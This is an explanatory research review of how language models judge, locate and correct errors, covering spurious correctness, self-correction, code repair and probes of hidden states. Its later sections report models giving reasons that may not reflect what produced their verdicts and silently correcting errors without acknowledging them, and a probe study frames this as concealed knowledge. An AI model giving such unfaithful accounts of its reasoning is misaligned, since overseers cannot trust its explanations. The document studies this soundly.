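All three judges flagged far more solutions than they could locate errors in, with gaps of 26 to 33 percentage points. Mittal and Arike warned that the high false-alarm rates exaggerate the judges' ability to detect errors, and subtracted those rates from the detection rates. The guessing correction, which also rescales the result, reduces the gaps to 19 to 22 points. On these figures, each judge located roughly three-quarters of the errors it recognised.

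In the remaining quarter, the judges may have mistakenly flagged a sound step, rather than detecting the real error and misplacing it. When they chose the wrong step, it tended to be too early. A judge that flags about half of all sound solutions will often flag a sound step before it reaches the altered one, and it could report only one step.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Mittal and Arike showed the judges a single step and the steps before it, and asked whether the step followed. The judges rejected 83–95% of altered steps and 10–30% of intact ones. After correction, they recognised 80%, 92% and 91% of the errors, in the same order as the table. A judge could therefore probably have rejected many of the altered steps it failed to locate in the full solution if someone had pointed them out. Neither experiment scored the judges' reasons, so we do not know how many of the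 correctly located errors they could also have explained.

### Preferring the better answer for the wrong reason

Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reason does not match a reference. On comparisons of two pieces of advice, it varies much more than accuracy does. A wrong reason in these comparisons may be a mistake about what matters, whereas a wrong reason in a proof is usually a mistake about mathematics.

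Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness for 20 models on three collections of preference data. Each pair of answers had a reference judgement explaining why one was better. Google's Gemini-3-Pro extracted the decisive factors from that reference and checked whether the tested model had explicitly identified them. It was instructed to reject vague statements, such as that one answer is "more detailed", and reasons that conflicted with the reference. The table gives accuracy on one collection, HelpSteer3, and spurious correctness on all three.

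| Model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

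On HelpSteer3, the accuracy of these six models differs by less than five points, but their spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge answers, was slightly more accurate than the general-purpose Qwen3-14B, but it gave both the right verdict and a matching reason in only 31% of cases, compared with 45% for Qwen3-14B.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team measured how many of the reasons that people gave also appeared in a model's explanation. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the human reviewers' comments into separate, specific points, about four per comparison. Each tested model gave its verdict and five reasons. Another model paired these reasons with the human points, using each at most once, and scored every pair from 0 to 1. Dividing the total score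 for a comparison by its number of human points gives the share of those points that the model recovered. Rationale consistency is the average of that share over all comparisons.

One user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100 characters. Human reviewers preferred the second response and made four points:

- The first response never mentions the name Tips.
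- It uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
- It exceeds the limit.
- The second response leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response. o3 made three of the four points, including the criticism of the response it preferred, and scored 75%. o3-mini praised the second response for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that described the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters". It did not check whether the first response broke the limit, and it scored zero.

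The same contrast held across the full test, where o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well to hide its aims, but their experiment didn't test for that, and o3-mini gave its shallow reasons openly.

Even the best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. This does not mean that 60% of its explanations were wrong, because a judge that names one decisive flaw out of four scores 0.25, although Lai and colleagues would probably count its reason as a match. Rationale consistency also averages over every comparison, including those where the model chose the wrong answer. The same model can therefore look very different on the two measures. Gemini-3-Pro had a spurious correctness of 5.6% on HelpSteer3, yet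 it was among the models whose explanations missed more than half of the human points. Those missing points matter more to somebody who wants a list of flaws to fix than to somebody who wants a reliable verdict, for whom one sound reason may be enough.

### Why a choice between two answers is different

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a second group at Alibaba, compared how often models reach the right result by bad reasoning when they solve mathematics problems and when they judge answers. This was very rare on the competition problems in MATH-500 and common when models judged answers in HelpSteer3. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave flawed critiques with 26.1% of its correct verdicts, Claude-3.7-Sonnet with 33.6%, and a small model trained to judge answers with 44.2%.

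In one illustration, a model picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but its explanation is that the answer has better structure and that both are factually correct. The human reviewer had found historical inaccuracies in the worse answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible results. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the correct answer to an open-ended mathematics problem, but a judge with two options can guess right half the time. The contrast is therefore between open-ended answers and two-way verdicts rather than between mathematics and matters of taste. Judging a proof as valid or invalid is also a two-way choice, and a correct verdict on VerifierBench can easily come with poor reasons. Gemini-2.5-Pro also applied different standards, comparing the mathematical reasoning with a correct solution but the critiques with what human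 reviewers had happened to mention.

Guessing also cannot explain the spread among judges. Suppose every wrong verdict is an unlucky guess and lucky guesses are equally common. Then a judge with accuracy *A* guessed (1 − *A*)/*A* of its correct verdicts. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, that share is 34%, but 59% of its correct verdicts had reasons that did not match. So at least some of its mismatched reasons must have come with verdicts that were not guesses.

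For GPT-5-thinking, the same calculation gives 32%, but the observed figure is 11.7%. Many of its wrong verdicts may have been reasoned disagreements with the human label, which is plausible where preferences are subjective. The model may also have guessed some winners and then found the expected reasons while defending its choices. A matching explanation shows that the model can state a good reason for its verdict, but not that the reason produced the verdict.

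When the verdict was wrong, the explanation was almost always wrong too. A correct verdict is much weaker evidence that the explanation is sound.

### Whose reasons count as correct?

All of these measurements compare an explanation with a reference that may be incomplete. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The authors' revision notes disclosed 109 errors. Any other objection from a model could be a false alarm or point to a mistake that the authors had not noticed or mentioned. The researchers counted these objections as false but described the resulting false-alarm rate as an upper limit.

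References for preference judgements can also omit valid points. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. A reviewer pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. When Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the reviews to a list of flaws, their procedure discarded this remark as irrelevant to the quality of the responses. GPT-5 also brought up Douglas Hurd, which matched nothing on the list, but its explanation still scored 100% because rationale consistency does not penalise additional reasons. A measure that required every objection to match would have counted the point as a mistake.

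When researchers plant an error in an answer, they know at least one correct reason to mark it down. Under the grading instructions in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an explanation counts as correct only if it names the planted error, so general praise for the better answer and complaints about other errors are rejected. This rule is stricter than the half marks in VerifierBench, but it too rejects valid complaints about flaws that nobody planted. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which studies judgements about software security weaknesses, instead plants errors in the judge's reasoning. It uses them to test an automatic checker, then applies the checker to real judgements, which have no labels for faulty reasoning.

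Language models grade critiques less accurately without a reference to compare them with. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested several automatic grading methods. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when it assessed the critiques unaided, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with those of human reviewers. The same change raised agreement from 27% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker grader.

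A more specific concern with the results from Lai and colleagues is that Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, graded the explanations and was also one of the models tested. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references by combining human reviewers' comments. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which answer won, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote its own justification for the winner. On those two datasets, a model that picked the right winner would be graded on how well its explanation matched Gemini's, which may not reflect why the people who supplied the label chose that answer.

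Gemini-3-Pro's results suggest that this helped it. On PPE-Preference it agreed with the human label in only 62.7% of cases, a lower rate than all but three of the 20 models. But when it did agree, its reasons failed to match in just 1.6% of cases. Gemini-3-Pro may simply tend to give the same reasons each time it defends the same answer. That seems more plausible than exceptional insight into people's reasons, given how poorly it predicted their choices.

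Lai and colleagues offered two replies to doubts about their method. First, they had people grade 53 explanations, and Gemini-3-Pro's grades matched the human grades well, with an F1 score of 0.90. However, all 53 explanations came from Qwen3-14B, so the check could not show whether Gemini favours its own. It also tested only the grading, not the references. Second, they noted that strong models from different companies have low rates of spurious correctness, which suggests that the reasons behind most preferences are fairly objective. The results for GPT-5-thinking partly support this, particularly on HelpSteer3, where the references are based on human comments.

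I would therefore give most weight to the HelpSteer3 results and set aside Gemini-3-Pro's own score, which leaves a range of 12% to 59% for the other models. Even these figures depend on the grading method. Lai and colleagues put Gemini-2.5-Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%, less than half the 26.1% that Wang, Wang and colleagues found for the same model when they compared its critiques directly with the human ones.

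## Can models correct errors that they cannot find?

To some extent they can. Models often correct a wrong answer once someone points out the faulty step, even if they seldom find such steps on their own. But the correction may just be a better second attempt, in which case it is weak evidence that the model understood the error. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, and several later studies build on their results.

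### Finding the first mistake

Tyen and colleagues built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The solutions cover five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects that change places, working out an order from clues, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right sequence (known as Dyck languages). None needs expert knowledge. On every task except the brackets, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Their agreement was above 0.97, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the brackets, the team mostly used a program.

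One solution puts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order:

1. The first letters are h, p, p and c.
2. So "credulity" comes first, then "hypochlorite", then "ponderosa" and "phone" in an order still to settle.
3. The second letters of those two words are o and h.
4. So "phone" comes before "ponderosa", and the order is "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa".
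5. The answer is "credulity", "hypochlorite", "phone", "ponderosa".

Step 4 is wrong because it drops "hypochlorite". The word reappears in step 5, so the final answer is right despite the mistake.

Five models had to identify the first wrong step by number or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an overall accuracy of 52.87% when the researchers asked for a yes or no on each step. It scored 39.80% when it saw the whole solution and had to name the step directly, and 43.40% when it reasoned in writing about each step before judging it. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 90.67% on tracking objects but 10.33% on working out an order.

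Judging a solution step by step gives a model many chances to object to something sound. Suppose that a judge rejects 90% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones, and that its errors are independent. To locate a mistake at step 8, it must accept the first seven steps and then reject the eighth, which happens with probability

0.95⁷ × 0.9 = 0.63.

A judge that is rarely wrong about a single step can therefore misplace or miss more than a third of such mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suspected a similar effect. On word-sorting solutions with no mistakes, GPT-4 was 88% accurate when it judged the whole solution and 59% accurate when it reasoned about each step.

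### Correcting a mistake at a known location

To test correction alone, the team gave PaLM 2 the location of each mistake and had it repair its own solutions by a method called backtracking. On the word-sorting example, backtracking works as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes the solution at temperature 0, which means that it always picks the likeliest next token.
2. The human label marks step 4 as the first mistake.
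3. The researchers delete step 4 and everything after it. PaLM 2 receives the original prompt and steps 1–3, and writes a new step 4 at temperature 1, which makes its choices vary.
4. If the new step is identical to the old one, the researchers take another, from up to eight attempts.
5. PaLM 2 continues from the new step to a final answer, again at temperature 0.

A good replacement for step 4 would put all four words in order. In this case the answer was already right, so backtracking could only leave it unchanged or make it wrong.

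The table compares the results with those for a randomly chosen location. It also gives the share of mistakes that PaLM 2 located by itself, using the best of the three prompts for each task.

| Task | Mistakes located unaided | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
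| Tracking objects | 56.9% | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Working out an order | 36.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 22.3% | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 17.8% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Tyen and colleagues concluded that models correct robustly and that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Giving the model the true location of a mistake clearly helped. But PaLM 2 did all the correcting, so its correction results should be compared with its own record at finding mistakes, and it was much better at correcting than at finding only on word sorting. The two percentages measure different things, since a fix requires the rest of the solution to come out right. The best prompts for finding mistakes also led PaLM 2 to reject more than half of the sound solutions on four of the five tasks. Even so, these figures suggest that PaLM 2 was rather poor at both finding and correcting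 mistakes.

Marking a step also reveals that a mistake exists, which a model working alone would have to detect. The random locations show how much a new attempt can improve results without knowing where the mistake is. They produced between 29% and 59% of the gain from the true location, partly because retrying a wrong answer cannot lower accuracy. A random location before the mistake can work as well as the true one, because PaLM 2 then rewrites the faulty step along with the rest.

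Backtracking also does not require the model to understand the error. PaLM 2 does not receive the deleted step or any comment on it, and the method uses that step only to reject an identical replacement. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* points out that continuing from a sound beginning requires only the abilities that produced the first solution.

The losses are uncertain because only 45 solutions per task, or 88 for brackets, began with a right answer. A loss of 11.1% is five answers. They matter a great deal in practice, since a capable model starts with many more right answers than wrong ones. If a share *p* of answers is right at the start, backtracking raises accuracy only when

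(1 − *p*) × share fixed > *p* × share spoiled.

The two sides are equal when *p* is 68% on word sorting and 87% on tracking objects. Above those levels, even a perfect locator would lower accuracy if the rates stayed the same. The rates might change, because a stronger model would probably have fewer mistakes hidden in its right answers.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated error locators that picked the right location a chosen percentage of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once the locator was about 60–70% accurate. GPT-4 fell short of that at 52.87%, as did small classifiers that the team trained on four tasks and tested on the fifth, which scored between 6% and 38%. The threshold is also lenient, because equal shares leave overall accuracy unchanged only if the model starts out right half the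 time. To break even, a model that starts at 90% must fix a share of its wrong answers nine times as large as the share of right answers it spoils.

### Correction without outside feedback

Knowing which answers are wrong can improve accuracy, even without knowing where the errors are. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the model's answers against the true ones, kept those that were right, and sent the wrong ones back to the model for up to two rounds of review and revision. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school arithmetic, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

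Elimination explains much of the second result. Each question has five options, so a model that rules out its wrong choice and guesses among the other four will be right within two attempts half the time. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Without the oracle, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer. Accuracy never rose above that of the first attempt:

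| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, arithmetic | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The GPT-4 and Llama-2 figures come from 200 questions per task, so the smaller changes involve only a few answers. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on everyday knowledge is probably partly due to the wording of the request, which may have led the model to switch to another option. Huang and colleagues tried several more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy still fell.

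They also explained some earlier reports of success. In one writing task, the revision request contained instructions missing from the original prompt. When they moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

The arithmetic of false alarms explains why a model that can correct errors may still make its answers worse. Take a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, and a critic that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the model repairs half of the flagged wrong answers, accuracy rises by

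10% × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points.

But the critic also flags 18% of all answers by mistake, more than twice as many as it flags correctly. If revision introduces errors into more than 22% of the mistakenly flagged answers, it breaks more answers than it fixes.

The 2026 *Structure Enables* study found the same imbalance in eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. When they judged their own solutions, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and left 66.9% of right ones alone. Revision then fixed 6.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the right ones. Asking for nine verdicts and revising only if all were negative reduced the share of right answers spoiled to 6.0%, but also reduced the share of wrong answers fixed to 3.5%. Correction produced a net gain on average with a simple safeguard, which restored the original answer whenever the model flagged a solution but could not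 locate an error, or ran out of attempts without approving a revision.

### Repairing code that fails its tests

Programmers can often reliably tell whether a program works by running it. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied models that write a program, explain a failure revealed by tests, and then write a repaired version. The error message may include an input on which the program gives the wrong output, but the model must still work out why the program fails and how to fix it.

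To test whether repair was limited by the quality of the explanations, the researchers took 40 failing programs written by GPT-4 and recruited 16 people to explain the faults. Each program had two human explanations and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation.

| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
|---|---|---|
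| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Thirty-two of GPT-4's 80 explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 written by people. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Olausson and colleagues concluded that weak explanations limit repair. Their other experiments support this conclusion, since weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations.

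However, a good explanation can identify the cause of a failure and also provide part of the correction. More than half of the human explanations proposed a specific small change to the code, and others suggested a different approach altogether.

The same figures show that repair was difficult in its own right. Although 60% of GPT-4's explanations seemed correct at a glance, only a third of its repairs passed, so explaining the faults in these programs was apparently easier for it than fixing them. Even with human explanations, over 90% of which seemed correct, nearly half of the repairs failed.

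Repair is also only worthwhile if it works better than starting again. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and tried to repair each one once, it solved 5% more problems than by writing the same total number of programs from scratch. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer. There was no such comparison for backtracking, so a completely new attempt might have achieved some of the same gains.

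### Errors in a model's own text

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it alone when the error appears in its own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer appears as something that the model has just written, and the model continues from there. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

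1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text / accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The average blind spot of 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. On tasks from BIG-Bench Mistake, the average was 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

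Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With that word, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Since "Wait" contains no information about the error, the models must already have had what they needed to correct many of these mistakes. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment did not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Huang and colleagues had found that self-correction failed in this way.

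Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples contain almost no cases in which a writer stops and changes course, whereas examples for reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning on 5,306 of these reasoning examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

The comparison changes both the apparent author of the error and the model's position in the conversation. A model answering a user begins a new turn with an error to respond to, while a model continuing its own text has just finished an answer and would usually stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two influences. The blind spot is therefore partly about when models reconsider, rather than whose errors they notice. This timing may also explain why Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance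 Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that open models often recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

Planted errors also exaggerate the problem, because they may be errors that the model would never make itself. Tsui therefore took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author was not enough for most of these errors.

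Breaking an argument into pieces may help more. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a simple formal language so that a program could check them. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation.

### How well do recent models find errors?

Knowing the right solution helps a model find an error, but less than one might expect. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in flawed math solutions. In a second condition, the models also saw a correct reference solution. In a third, they first used the reference to correct the flawed solution, keeping its method and style, and then looked for the error. The table shows results for four of the models on the harder of two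 datasets, where solutions averaged 13 steps and random guessing scored 9.5%.

| Model | Flawed solution only | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Correcting the solution first made the error easier for most models to find. A reference solution may take a different approach from the flawed one, so their steps do not line up, whereas a corrected version differs from the flawed solution mainly where something went wrong.

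In one attempted correction, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, left the faulty step in place and added contradictory steps later to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the whole problem by itself. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted this as a successful correction. Across the six models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could locate an error in someone else's solution.

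*Structure Enables* reports better results when models write their reasoning one complete step at a time. After an oracle identified an answer as wrong, the model looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it. The part it kept was free of errors 60–80% of the time with separate steps, compared with 30–45% with ordinary continuous reasoning. An error-free start made a successful correction two to four times as likely.

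A model could achieve this by always returning to step 1, but the larger models mostly chose steps close to the true error. However, three stronger models identified the "true" errors, and all three agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time. Accuracy rose by 20–40% over ordinary reasoning, but some of that gain may come from the format, which could raise accuracy before any correction. The researchers left open whether the method corrects errors or succeeds by resampling.

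Newer models have beaten the 2023 results on BIG-Bench Mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, which outperformed other models of similar and larger size and came close to perfect scores on some tasks. Researchers also use recent models to label errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, given a reference solution, to mark the first wrong step in mathematics solutions.

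Recent models still miss about half of the decisive mistakes in records of AI agents at work. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 chose the same step as human annotators in 45.2% of the runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. In repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The best automatic method in 2025 scored 14.2% on the larger collection these runs come from, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). That score is not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues left out 58 runs of a different type. They also cut each step to 1,500 characters, so the models may have missed some mistakes because the evidence had been removed.

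## What do a model's internal states show about flaws it does not mention?

A model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it produces text, often predict whether an answer is wrong better than the model's own verdict does. Several teams have concluded that models detect errors without mentioning them. The predictions are reliable, but many have a simpler explanation, such as the difficulty of the question.

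### How a probe works

As a language model reads or writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list is called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. To build one for errors, researchers collect hidden states from answers they know to be right or wrong, and fit a weight *w* for each activation *h*, plus a constant *b*. The probe then computes

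*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Pr[error] = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the two activations are 2 and −1, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.5, then *z* is 1 and the probability of an error is 73%.

Fitting the probe does not change the model, so a successful probe shows that the hidden state already contains information about errors in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may not use this information when it writes.

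Like a discriminator, a probe may score well by detecting hard questions rather than anything about the answer. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. One such method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state while the model writes.

### Probes that outperform the model's own verdict

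In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On three tasks, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. When the researchers asked the models whether their answers were true, the AUROC was only 0.40 to 0.74.

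Some of the probes' success had nothing to do with the answer, since a probe applied to the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.72 to 0.82. But question difficulty cannot explain all of it, because accuracy also rose on all three tasks when Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The gain was 30 to 40 points on some groups of trivia questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. On a task unlike the one it was trained on, however, a probe rarely beat the model's output probabilities, so these probes do not seem to detect a general signal that something is wrong.

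*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares only answers to the same question, which removes the influence of difficulty. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.98, and ranked five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, but it gave its top answer only a 47% chance of being right, so a 50% cutoff would have rejected every answer.

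Across three models and four kinds of fact, the probe always beat the best score based on the model's output, by 40% on average. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled answers to similar questions, while the model gave its verdict without such help. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to a predictor that already has information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base, they added less than 0.005. Knowing which identifier the question concerned was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98 with the Qwen model, so a probe could do well on that task without assessing the answer. Probes can also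 draw on different sources of information. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from key words in the question and traced part of the signal to the generated answer alone.

### Predicting an error before it happens

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect errors in their own reasoning while expressing confidence in it. They trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 200 others. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. The model's average confidence rating was 4.55 out of 5 when its reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

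The probe reached 0.79 after the first step, before any error had appeared in the text. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as early awareness, but the prediction more likely reflects a hard problem or an unpromising start, since a model cannot detect a mistake it has not yet made. A classifier that read only the words of the first step scored 0.59. They take this lower score as evidence that the model conceals what it knows, but the hidden state can also reflect the question, which the classifier did not see.

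The probe did much worse at choosing among several attempts at the same problem, where knowing the problem's difficulty doesn't help. Given 12 attempts, it picked a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. With the 3B model, the probe did capture some information beyond difficulty. On 18 problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones.

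Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the reasoning. Steering away from errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Mixing in activations from a correct attempt, in equal parts, reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. But the mixing made the output incoherent, so that result is weak evidence about any one signal. The experiments show that these methods could not exploit the signal, but they don't establish whether the model uses it.

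### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for models that act on an error without mentioning it. They studied three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. All four are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a separate final answer.

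One problem, from the GSM8K set of school arithmetic questions, concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The experiment ran as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a line of reasoning that ended in an arithmetic error: Janet uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs.
2. The researchers put this text at the start of the model's reasoning.
3. R1-32B continued from there, subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded that Janet makes $20.
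4. In its final answer, the model set out the calculation again with 3 + 4 = 7 and arrived at $18, which is right.

The R1 models reached the right answer after wrong reasoning on 55.1%, 77.4% and 74.0% of the GSM8K problems, in order of size. They openly corrected the error in their reasoning on under 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error on 42.7% and recovered silently on 20.1%. Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to "hidden critique ability", their term for an internal mechanism that detects the error.

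The correction is visible in the model's output. In Janet's case, the final answer gives the correct sum, which contradicts the reasoning just above it, without any acknowledgement that the earlier sum was wrong.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, had already reported very similar behaviour in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, although Phan and colleagues believed that nobody had documented it before. They changed a number in each model's worked solution, let the model continue, and checked by hand whether it recovered openly, by pointing out the error, or silently, by reaching the right answer without mentioning it. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger errors, GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while the increase for the other two models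 was mostly in silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues infer that open and silent recovery depend on different mechanisms.

### Detecting the error or solving the problem again?

The same pattern would appear if the model ignored its reasoning and solved the problem afresh, or if it remembered the answer from training. Phan and colleagues tested both explanations. The table shows the share of all runs in which wrong reasoning preceded a right answer. The second row covers runs on rewritten GSM8K problems, and the other rows cover runs on the original problems.

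| Condition | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted error | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Same, with new numbers and names in the problem | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Same, with the question hidden | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Same, with an answer that must begin "Based on my thinking above," | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| Same, with reasoning that stops right after the error | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
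| No inserted error | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The results on rewritten problems make memory an unlikely explanation. The tests of whether the model solves the problem afresh are much weaker. Phan and colleagues hid the question so that the model would have only the faulty reasoning, but that reasoning repeats the facts of the problem (16 eggs, three for breakfast, four for muffins, $2 each). R1-32B could still redo the whole calculation, and it did so in its answer. The compulsory opening words do not prevent a new calculation either. In the published example, the model writes "Based on my thinking above," and then recalculates everything.

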